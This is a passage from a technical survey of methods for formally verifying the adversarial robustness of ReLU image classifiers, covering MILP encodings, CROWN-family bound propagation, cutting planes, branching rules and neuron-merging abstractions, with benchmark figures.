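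The solver also uses bounds on the output scores. If a rival class's highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, the rival can never have the top score, so the solver drops it.

The second technique is to compute the limits only for inputs within the perturbation budget. Suppose valid inputs to the two-input network run from −5 to 5. Limits that hold for all of them put z1 and z2 between −10 and 10. This is the same as choosing M = 10, and it loosens the first bound at ε = 1 from −0.5 to −8.5. However, the solver can compute these wider limits once and reuse them for every image.

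The third technique uses separate values for l and u instead of one constant M for both sides. Consider a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 9. When the input is zero, the correct output is zero, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.9 with separate bounds and up to 4.5 with M = 9 on both sides.

Tjeng and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time to measure the effect of each. They used the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and allowed perturbations of up to ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. All times are averages per image.

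| Version | Computing limits | Solving the MILP | Total | Search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three techniques | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Limits for all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant for both sides | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

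The third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on the reusable limits. In the full version, nearly all the time goes into computing limits, and for more than 95% of images the solver never has to branch. Using one constant takes a lot of time, also mostly for computing limits. This is probably because looser triangles in early layers make the linear programs for later layers less informative, so fewer neurons turn out to be stable.

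The running time also depends on the MILP software. The average was 3.52 seconds with Gurobi, compared with 18.92 seconds with Cbc and 35.78 seconds with GLPK, which are both open-source solvers. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of images.

### Exact error rates and the examples PGD missed

With this solver, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the exact adversarial error of several MNIST classifiers, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some change within the budget. For the network in the ablation, the error was 4.38% at ε = 0.1. The solver found an adversarial example or a certificate for every test image the network classified correctly, in about ten hours on eight processor cores. The best earlier method could only show that the error was at most 5.82%.

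PGD can only underestimate this error. The table compares PGD's results with the exact figures for four networks of the same shape, each trained for a different budget.

| ε | Error without an attack | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

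At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable images in a test set of 10,000. At ε = 0.4, it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and gave PGD one random start on each. It nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. They explained that fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example when all such examples lie near the edge of the box. More restarts would probably have found some of the missing ones. They also noted that someone could make a network appear robust to PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just within ε of the original images.

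The largest network tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any complete method had handled before. At a budget of 8/255, the solver took an average of 15 seconds per image and timed out on only 0.31% of images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of images even when they were unaltered, and its adversarial error was between 77.29% and 77.60%.

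### Why neuron count did not decide the time

The five MNIST networks below all have a budget of ε = 0.1. Their developers trained each one to be robust using either adversarial examples from PGD or upper bounds on the worst possible loss. They calculated these bounds with either linear programs or semidefinite programs (another kind of convex relaxation).

| Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out (of 9) | Average time |
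|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Linear-program bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The smaller network had nearly as many unstable ReLUs, and the solver could not rule out any rival class in advance. The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have the same layers, yet one took 39 times as long as the other. In the large CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 2% of the ReLUs were unstable.

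Tjeng and colleagues believe that robust training causes this stability. It requires the network's output to change little within the budget around each image, and keeping most neurons from switching there is one way to achieve this. The effect can depend closely on the training budget. In the faster network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for ε = 0.1, the number of neurons that the solver could not prove stable rose abruptly once the budget exceeded 0.102.

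These results therefore don't show that the solver could handle ordinary networks with 100,000 ReLUs. The speed comparison with Reluplex used networks that had only 40 and 60 neurons and weren't trained for robustness. The incomplete methods were also weak on those networks, where their best certified distance under the ℓ∞ norm was less than half the true minimum distortion.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

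Developers can therefore train a network to reduce the solver's work. Xiao and colleagues did this by first removing weights and then making more neurons stable. Fewer non-zero weights mean fewer terms in each linear program.

They began with an MNIST classifier trained on PGD examples. With an hour per image, the solver could certify only 19% of the first 100 test images at ε = 0.1. They then added three standard techniques in turn:

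- ℓ1 regularisation adds a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. The certified share rose to 82.17%, with a limit of only two minutes per image.
- Setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero raised it to 89.13%.
- Removing ReLUs that rarely switch raised it to 91.58%. A ReLU that was on for fewer than 10% of the training images became a constant zero, and one that was off for fewer than 10% became linear.

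The average solving time fell from 2,970 seconds to 6.43 seconds, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.17% to 98.94%.

Their own technique adds a penalty for unstable neurons to the training objective. The product l · u is positive for stable neurons and negative for unstable ones. The sign of the product would be an exact test, but it gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it stays constant until it jumps. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute:

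−tanh(1 + l · u).

A neuron with bounds of 1 and 2 contributes about −1, while one with bounds of −2 and 2 contributes about +1. Interval arithmetic supplies the bounds during training because it needs only matrix multiplications and works with backward passes. It classifies some stable neurons as unstable, but never an unstable neuron as stable.

A light penalty made MNIST networks 4 to 13 times faster to verify and lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of its previous level and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

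The price was much higher on CIFAR-10, as the results at a budget of 8/255 show.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Correct under PGD attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified within two minutes | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The certified share nearly tripled, but this doesn't prove that the second network is more robust. The true share of images with no adversarial example lies between the last two figures in each column, which is between 7.09% and 31.28% for the first network and between 20.27% and 26.78% for the second. The first network may be more robust and the solver too slow to confirm it.

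Network size still mattered. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, Xiao and colleagues also used the penalty to train a network with about ten times as many ReLUs. It was slightly more accurate under PGD attack than the smaller network (93.25% against 92.05%), but the solver certified only 59.60% of the images tested, compared with 80.68% for the smaller one. Part of this difference may come from the training, because memory limits forced them to use the basic version of interval arithmetic for the larger network.

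### Stronger inequalities for each neuron

If a network is already trained and nobody wants to change it, another option is to improve the MILP itself. The triangle uses only the range of z, but z is a weighted sum of several inputs whose ranges are also known. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) used these input ranges in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*.

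The two-input network shows how much it can help. At ε = 1, x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Zero is also at most 1 + x2, because x2 is at least −1. Therefore

h1 ≤ 1 + x2, and by the same reasoning h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This is the exact answer, and a single linear program finds it. With the triangles alone, the solver needed a tree of five nodes.

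The triangle relaxation gets looser as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and half of them are at 0.1 and half at −0.1, the sum is zero, so the neuron outputs zero. The triangle relaxation allows an output of up to 5, whereas the tightest relaxation allows only zero.

That relaxation can be written in two ways, and both make the problem much larger. One gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. For a layer with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, this raises the number of continuous variables from 1,284 to 393,284. The other adds no variables but needs one inequality for every subset of the neuron's inputs. Two inputs give four subsets, which correspond to the third and fourth inequalities of the standard encoding and two new ones. With 784 inputs, there are about 10²³⁶ subsets.

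Anderson and colleagues made the second version usable by adding inequalities only as needed. Given a solution of the relaxation, their procedure checks each input once to find the inequality that the solution violates most. At ε = 1, the triangles give the solution (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. The procedure returns exactly the two inequalities above, because both limit the outputs to 1 at that point. Extra inequalities like these, which remove false solutions and keep all the real ones, are called cuts.

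They tested the method on two MNIST classifiers with 692 ReLUs, one trained normally and the other with ℓ1 regularisation. The tests used ε = 0.1 and 100 images per network, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The times are geometric means, which give less weight to the slowest runs.

| | Ordinary training | ℓ1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs that limits alone prove stable | 27.8% | 73.1% |
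| Standard encoding with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| A copy of the inputs for every neuron | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Standard encoding with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |

On the ordinary network, the standard encoding timed out on 79 of the 100 images. The new cuts made the solver seven times faster on that network and 47 times faster on the regularised one, which was slightly more accurate. The gain was less clear on harder problems. In a shorter version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of cuts nearly matched the bounds from a leading MILP solver in far less time.

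Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, sought a compromise between the two extremes. They divide each neuron's inputs into N groups and treat each group's weighted sum as a single input. One group gives a relaxation as strong as the standard encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. For values of N in between, each neuron needs N extra variables or 2^N inequalities, so 784 inputs in four groups need four variables or 16 inequalities.

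The grouping affects how much the extra variables help. Suppose four inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If a group pairs a small weight with a large one, its weighted sum can reach 101, and a limit on that sum barely restricts the input with the small weight. Tsay and colleagues therefore group inputs with similar weights. Each group also needs its own limits, and computing these for N groups with linear programs takes at least 2N programs per neuron, compared with two for the standard encoding.

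Using more groups always tightens the relaxation but slows every node of the search, so the tightest version can take longer overall than the standard encoding. In tests that included finding the worst adversarial example and certifying that none exists, the intermediate versions solved 25% more problems within an hour than the standard encoding, and were 2.2 times faster on average on solved problems.

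Improvements of this size don't stop solving time from growing with network size. In another experiment in their 2024 paper on searches without a tree, Tong and colleagues used Gurobi to maximise the output of networks with random weights, which had not been trained to make their neurons stable. The smallest network had ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The researchers thought Gurobi was very unlikely to finish within an hour on anything larger.

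## Relaxation, splitting and graphics processors, from 2018

Gurobi and similar programs solve the linear program for a neural network with general-purpose algorithms, which are hard to run on graphics processors. A search over thousands of cases needs thousands of these linear programs. From 2018, researchers increasingly replaced the general-purpose algorithms with methods that exploit the layered structure of a network. These methods compute a bound with little more than matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at the same time.

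### Two lines for each neuron

The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU has one upper edge and two lower ones. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keep the upper edge and replace the lower two with a single line through the origin. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the output h satisfies

a · z ≤ h ≤ u · (z − l)/(u − l),

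where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Their method, CROWN, starts at the network's output and works backwards to the input, replacing each h with one of its two lines. For a lower bound, it uses the upper line wherever h has a negative coefficient, because a larger h then makes the result smaller. Where the coefficient is positive, it uses the lower line.

In the two-input network at ε = 1, the upper line for both neurons is h ≤ 1 + z/2. Substituting it into the margin gives

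2.5 − h1 − h2 ≥ 2.5 − (1 + z1/2) − (1 + z2/2) = 0.5 − x1.

Since x1 is at most 1, the margin is at least −0.5. The triangle relaxation gave the same bound, but required solving a linear program. Interval arithmetic gave only −1.5, because it can't cancel x2 as CROWN does here. In general, CROWN ends with a linear function of the input, which is lowest over a box when each coordinate is at whichever end of its range gives the lower value. Similar formulas exist for balls in the ℓ2 norm and other norms.

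In a deeper network, the lines for each layer depend on that layer's limits l and u. CROWN therefore bounds the first layer, uses the result to bound the second, and so on, with a separate pass back to the input for each layer. For m layers of n neurons, the work grows polynomially, in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the depth quadruples it and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

On a single processor core, Zhang and colleagues computed certified distances for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute. On their larger ReLU networks, these distances were 19–26% greater than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose upper and lower lines are always parallel. However, for a CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer, the average certified ℓ∞ distance was only 0.00114. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is less than a third of the step between adjacent levels in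 an image with 256 brightness levels, so the certificate was too weak to cover even the smallest change to a stored image.

CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which a MILP cannot represent exactly. CROWN only needs one line above the curve and one below it.

### Adjustable slopes

The limits l and u determine the upper line, but the slope a of the lower line is a free choice. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The smallest area does not always give the best final bound, though. Suppose the margin of the two-input network feeds another layer, so that the solver also needs an upper limit on it. Using the lower lines, with the same slope for both neurons,

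2.5 − h1 − h2 ≤ 2.5 − a · (z1 + z2) = 2.5 − 2a · x1.

The highest value of this expression in the box is 2.5 + 2a. The rule sets a = 1, which gives 4.5, while a = 0 gives the exact answer, 2.5.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) improves the bounds with a gradient-based procedure that adjusts the slopes, a method now called α-CROWN. It resembles a gradient attack but changes the slopes of the relaxation instead of the input. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early may give a looser bound but never a false certificate. The resulting verifier was up to five times faster than the best earlier verifiers.

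### Earlier solvers as forms of branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, many inputs remain undecided, so a complete solver still has to split the problem into cases. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that several published solvers are forms of branch and bound, the procedure that MILP solvers use. Each needs a rule for choosing the next case, a way to split it, and ways to compute upper and lower bounds on the smallest margin in each case. The search ends when the overall upper and lower bounds are close enough.

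Described this way, the solvers of 2017 differ mainly in how they split and how they compute lower bounds.

| Solver | How it splits | How it rules out a case |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | On a ReLU that still violates its equation after repeated repairs | Contradictions between the equations and the variables' limits |
| Ehlers's solver | A logic solver chooses which neurons are on | A linear approximation of the whole network |
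| MILP solvers | On a binary variable with a fractional value | A linear program with triangle relaxations |

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) developed this description into a family of algorithms that includes the earlier methods as special cases. Their rule for splitting on ReLUs worked on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods often failed. Because the parts of the algorithm are separate, researchers can improve one without changing the others, for example by keeping the search and replacing only the linear program with a method such as CROWN.

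### Multipliers for split decisions

Replacing the linear program with plain CROWN loses some information. When the solver considers the case in which a neuron is off, CROWN sets that neuron's output to zero, but it does not use the condition z ≤ 0 to restrict the inputs. In the five-node tree for the two-input network, this makes no difference, and CROWN gives the same five bounds as the linear programs. But suppose the first layer has a third neuron, which receives

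z3 = 2x1 + x2 − 1.5.

At ε = 1, z3 can be as high as 1.5, so the third neuron is unstable. If the first neuron is off, x1 + x2 is at most zero, so z3 is at most −0.5 and the third neuron must also be off. Plain CROWN does not use the first neuron's state and still gives an upper limit of 1.5, which can lead to an unnecessary split.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β, which must be zero or positive:

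z3 ≤ 2x1 + x2 − 1.5 − β · (x1 + x2).

The inequality holds throughout this case, because subtracting a number that is zero or negative can't lower the right-hand side. With β = 0 the limit is 1.5, as before. It falls to 0.5 with β = 0.5 and to −0.5 with β = 1, which proves that the third neuron is off. The solver adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient steps, and again every permitted value gives a valid bound.

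The solver can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. For example, no input in the box has the first neuron off and the third one on. If the solver creates this case anyway and gives both conditions a multiplier of t, its lower bound on the margin rises by at least 0.5t, so the bound grows without limit as t increases. This shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN can't detect empty cases, so a complete solver that uses it still needs a linear-program solver to check for them.

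Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best slopes and multipliers, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program if both use the same limits for the neurons. In practice β-CROWN can give a better bound, because it can tighten the limits of earlier layers in the same optimisation, whereas the linear program takes them as given.

### Thousands of cases on one processor

All the cases in a search use the same network weights and differ only in their limits, slopes and multipliers, so a graphics processor can stack many cases and take them back through each layer in one large matrix multiplication. For a classifier with 6,244 ReLUs, storing four 32-bit numbers per neuron takes about 100 kilobytes per case. Ten thousand cases need about a gigabyte, plus memory for intermediate results. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on these methods, ran in the 2026 solver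 competition on a machine whose graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems per network and a one-hour limit per problem. The table shows averages for two of the networks. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

| Method | Base: time | Base: cases | Base: timed out | Deep: time | Deep: cases | Deep: timed out |
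|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 s | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

With the same splitting rule on the Base network, the solver that used linear programs examined about 0.4 cases per second and β-CROWN about 2,250. The average time fell only tenfold, partly because β-CROWN examined 500 times as many cases. The other methods' results come from their own developers, so hardware differences also affect the comparison.

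On the Deep network, β-CROWN needed far fewer cases than *Fast and Complete*, which does not include the split conditions in its bounds. This is consistent with the multipliers preventing unnecessary splits, although the two programs may also differ in other ways.

Some verifiers still use general-purpose solvers on small networks. For small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing tighter limits with a MILP solver before starting the search. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

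### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

Better slopes and multipliers can tighten a bound only as far as the underlying relaxation allows. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much this limit matters. They first brought all the linear-relaxation verifiers they knew of into one framework. They then solved the framework's best relaxation exactly for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, some normally and some for robustness.

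Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly improve on the fast verifiers' bounds, so the gap between those bounds and PGD's results did not come mainly from shortcuts in the verifiers. The experiment took more than 22 CPU-years, or about eight days on a thousand processor cores. Part of the gap could also come from adversarial examples that PGD missed, but the result shows that faster or more accurate ways of solving the same relaxation would not have helped much.

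The limit applies to relaxations that use only the range of each neuron's total input z, such as the triangles that gave −0.5 instead of 0.5 for the two-input network. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit. It still treats one neuron at a time, but uses inequalities like those Anderson and colleagues devised for MILPs. A fast propagation method using such inequalities gave better results than the strongest possible method based on triangles alone.

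### Constraints on several neurons

Another way to get past the limit is to constrain several neurons together. In the two-input network at ε = 1, adding Anderson and colleagues' two inequalities gives such a constraint, h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is enough on its own to give the exact bound of 0.5.

PRIMA, a verifier from 2021, applies constraints of this kind to many groups of neurons. Wang and colleagues compared it with β-CROWN and with SDP-FO, which uses a tighter but much slower semidefinite relaxation. The table gives verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives the share that PGD failed to attack, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm.

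| Network and budget | CROWN | PRIMA | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 44.5% (136 s) | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 21.5% (0.5 s) | 38.0% (344 s) | 32.8% (over 25 h) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 23.5% (0.4 s) | 37.5% (34 s) | 39.6% (over 25 h) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |

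CNN-B, the largest of these networks, has 16,634 ReLUs. PRIMA certified far more images than plain CROWN, and β-CROWN certified even more by using a looser relaxation with many splits. Under ℓ∞ budgets, examining many cases with little computation for each worked better than computing one tight bound. β-CROWN's advantage was smallest on CNN-A-Mix, where it certified only 1.9 percentage points more than SDP-FO.

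Constraints that each involve several neurons are also slow to compute for a whole network, so Shmuel and Katz apply them only to a few neurons. They choose these with the rules that solvers normally use to decide where to split, which pick out neurons whose individual relaxations are too loose. On fully connected MNIST networks, this reduced Marabou's running time by 17%, in addition to the increase in solved problems.

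### Cutting planes

Cutting-plane methods add such inequalities to the bound with multipliers, as β-CROWN does for splits. In the two-input network, the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 with a multiplier of γ changes the expression to be bounded into

2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ · (h1 + h2 − 2).

The added term is never positive, so any lower bound on this expression is also a lower bound on the margin. With γ = 0 the bound is −0.5, with γ = 0.5 it is 0, and with γ = 1 it is 0.5.

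GCP-CROWN, from 2022, accepts general linear inequalities of this kind and takes them from a MILP solver. BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from the search tree. If the solver has certified the case in which neurons 3 and 7 are both off, any adversarial example must turn on at least one of them. With a binary variable for each neuron, equal to 1 when the neuron is on, this becomes a3 + a7 ≥ 1. The solver can use this cut in every other branch, so it does not have to exclude the same combination again.

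The benefit depends on the problem. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, ran BICCOS and β-CROWN on 14 networks under ℓ2 budgets, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem. They left out GCP-CROWN because its procedure does not generate suitable cuts for ℓ2 budgets. BICCOS certified at most 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN, and on the largest network, with 62,464 ReLUs, both certified 6% of images. These results are weak evidence about ℓ∞ problems, for which researchers have mainly developed these methods.

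### Clipping the input region

Domain clipping uses linear conditions to remove parts of the input region that no longer need checking. For the two-input network at ε = 1, CROWN gave a lower bound of 0.5 − x1 on the margin. The margin is therefore positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so an adversarial example could only lie where x1 is between 0.5 and 1.

If the solver repeats the calculation for this smaller region, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 and the upper line becomes h ≤ 0.4 + 0.8z. The margin is then at least 1.7 − 1.6x1, which is never below 0.1. Together, the two calculations certify the whole box without any splits.

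With many inputs, one condition may not narrow the range of any single input. For example, if a hundred inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 must sum to at least zero, each can still take any value in its range. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, therefore also uses the conditions to tighten the limits of neurons directly. The conditions can come from split decisions as well as from bounds on the output, so a split may shrink the remaining region for the rest of that branch.

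### Semidefinite bounds for ℓ2 budgets

Methods that give every neuron its own range work poorly when the budget is in the ℓ2 norm. The allowed inputs then form a ball, and the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for 784 pixels.

A semidefinite relaxation adds variables for products of values, such as z1² and z1 · z2, so it can express a limit on a sum of squares, which describes a ball much better than a box does. But Chiu and colleagues consider full semidefinite methods too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN, from 2025, uses the semidefinite relaxation only to derive better lines for each layer, and otherwise works like CROWN.

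In the two-input network with an ℓ2 budget of 1, each neuron's input ranges from −1.41 to 1.41, so bounding the neurons separately gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.41 + x1 and a margin of at least 0.09. But z1² + z2² is at most 2, so the two inputs can't both be 1.41. The bound only has to hold for pairs within this limit, so SDP-CROWN can lower it to h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1. The margin is then at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum.

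This example is unusually favourable because the first layer turns the ball of inputs into another ball. Most layers stretch and tilt the ball. If two neurons receive x1 + x2 and x1 + 0.9x2, their inputs are always nearly equal, so the possible pairs form a thin, slanted ellipse. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in one aligned with the axes, which also contains many pairs of very different values. The enclosure is reasonably tight only for Lipschitz-regularised networks, which are trained to limit how strongly they can react to a small change in input.

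In the 2026 version, Chiu and colleagues keep the slanted shape in the calculation. This normally requires checking a condition on a large, dense matrix at every step. They replace that condition with a stricter one that mainly compares each diagonal entry with the sum of the other entries in its row. In convolutional layers, most of the entries are zero. The resulting bound is somewhat looser but still valid. The new version also adjusts the slopes of the lines freely, whereas the original takes them from α-CROWN.

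The table shows verified accuracy on three of their networks. Again, the last column is the share of images that PGD failed to attack.

| Network and ℓ2 budget | ReLUs | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 version | 2026 version with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 4,804 | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 6,244 | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
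| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-regularised, 8/255 | 62,464 | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

For ℓ2 budgets, tightening the relaxation helped far more than splitting a loose one further. The improvement was greatest on networks without Lipschitz regularisation, but the largest of these has only 6,244 ReLUs. On the network with 62,464 ReLUs, the original SDP-CROWN was already within nine percentage points of the upper limit.

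### Choosing the next neuron to split

The choice of which neuron to split determines how quickly the branches close. BaBSR, the rule from Bunel and colleagues, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. FSB, or filtered smart branching, uses BaBSR to select a few candidates, computes the bounds each split would give, and picks the best. In Wang and colleagues' test on the Base network, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average number of cases by 59%.

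Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend this simulation to two levels of splits. They choose 10 or 15 candidates and prefer splits that help in both of the resulting cases, because the solver has to close both. One of their scores counts the neurons that become stable. If a neurons become stable in one case and b in the other, the score is

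a · b/(a + b + 1).

A split that makes five neurons stable in each case scores 2.3, while a split that makes nine stable in one case and only one in the other scores 0.8. Because the simulation takes time, they use it only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects every later case.

The simulation can also provide information that holds whichever neuron the solver chooses to split. If a neuron is on in both simulated cases, it must be on in the original problem. Davis and colleagues use this information in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter limits on neurons can make the final bound looser.

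The improvement from lookahead varied. With BaBSR in Marabou, it increased the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 in one set, but made almost no difference in several others. It reduced the time for one difficult problem from 538 to 66 seconds and increased the time for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. The α,β-CROWN tests used networks with up to 31.6 million parameters. On certified problems that required splitting, lookahead was 15–24% faster on average than FSB, but solved only two more problems across six sets.

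### The remaining growth

Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute. On CNN-A-Adv, the 2026 version of SDP-CROWN averaged 25 seconds per image before any splitting, compared with 8 for the original. To make splitting practical, Chiu and colleagues compute the slowest part of the bound once and reuse it in every case, even though recomputing it could give tighter results.

Chiu and colleagues also note that splitting, cutting planes and clipping based on linear relaxations tend to work less well as the budget grows and more neurons become unstable.

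Faster hardware gives only limited help. In the test on the Base network, β-CROWN with FSB examined about 1,760 cases per second, or 6.3 million in an hour, which is fewer than the 8.4 million activation patterns that 23 unstable neurons can have. Each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of patterns, so a processor a thousand times faster could cover only about ten more neurons in the same time. The classifier with 6,244 ReLUs had at least 800 unstable ones. Solving such problems still depends on bounds tight enough to close nearly all branches near the top of the tree.

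## Simplifying the network before the solver runs, 2020 to 2022

The solvers described so far take the network as trained. Another way to save work is to first build a smaller network whose certificates also hold for the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build this smaller network, which they call an abstraction, by merging neurons. They presented their paper, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, at a conference in 2020.

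Their method assumes a network with one output and checks whether that output can ever exceed a given number. A search for an adversarial example has this form if the output is the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, and the number is zero. The abstraction's output must be at least as high as the original's for every allowed input. So if the abstraction's output never exceeds the number, the original's can't either, but if it does, the original's may or may not.

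### Merging neurons that push the same way

Merging neurons is safe only if one knows how each neuron affects the output. Elboher and colleagues label a neuron increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if raising it lowers the output. They assign the labels layer by layer, working back from the output. A label stays the same across a positive weight and reverses across a negative one, because a ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease.

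Many neurons raise the network's output through one connection and lower it through another. For example, a neuron may have a weight of 2 to an increasing neuron and a weight of 3 to a decreasing one. Elboher and colleagues replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and so compute the same value. One copy keeps only the weight of 2 and is increasing, and the other keeps only the weight of 3 and is decreasing. They also make separate copies for positive and negative outgoing weights, so a neuron may need four copies. The network's output stays the same, but the number of hidden neurons can quadruple.

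Two neurons in the same layer can then merge if they have the same label and their outgoing weights have the same sign. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the two originals' outgoing weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two originals for increasing neurons, and the smaller for decreasing neurons. Values from a ReLU layer are never negative, so larger weights can only raise the merged neuron's value. If all possible pairs merge, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer.

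In the two-input network, both hidden neurons are increasing, because each adds to the rival's score. The inputs can be negative, so we first measure them from the lower end of their range, as u1 = x1 + ε and u2 = x2 + ε. The neurons then receive u1 + u2 − 2ε and u1 − u2. Taking the larger of the two neurons' weights on each input, and the larger of their constants, gives one merged neuron that receives u1 + u2 and has an outgoing weight of 2.

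The rival's score in this smaller network can reach 8ε. At ε = 0.3 that is 2.4, below the correct class's 2.5, so one neuron is enough for a certificate. At ε = 1 the solver finds a false adversarial example at the input (1, 1), where the rival scores 8 in the smaller network but only 2 in the original.

### Refining after a false example

When this happens, the method makes the abstraction more accurate by separating an original neuron from a merged one, then runs the solver again. Researchers call this counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It must end, because after enough separations no neurons remain merged. In the two-input network at ε = 1, a single separation restores the original network, so the first run of the solver was wasted.

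Elboher and colleagues use the false example to decide which neuron to separate. In one illustration, they merge three increasing neurons, and the solver returns the false example (1, 0).

| Neuron | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Value at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| All three merged | 4 | −1 | 4 |

For each original neuron, they multiply the largest change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so they separate the first.

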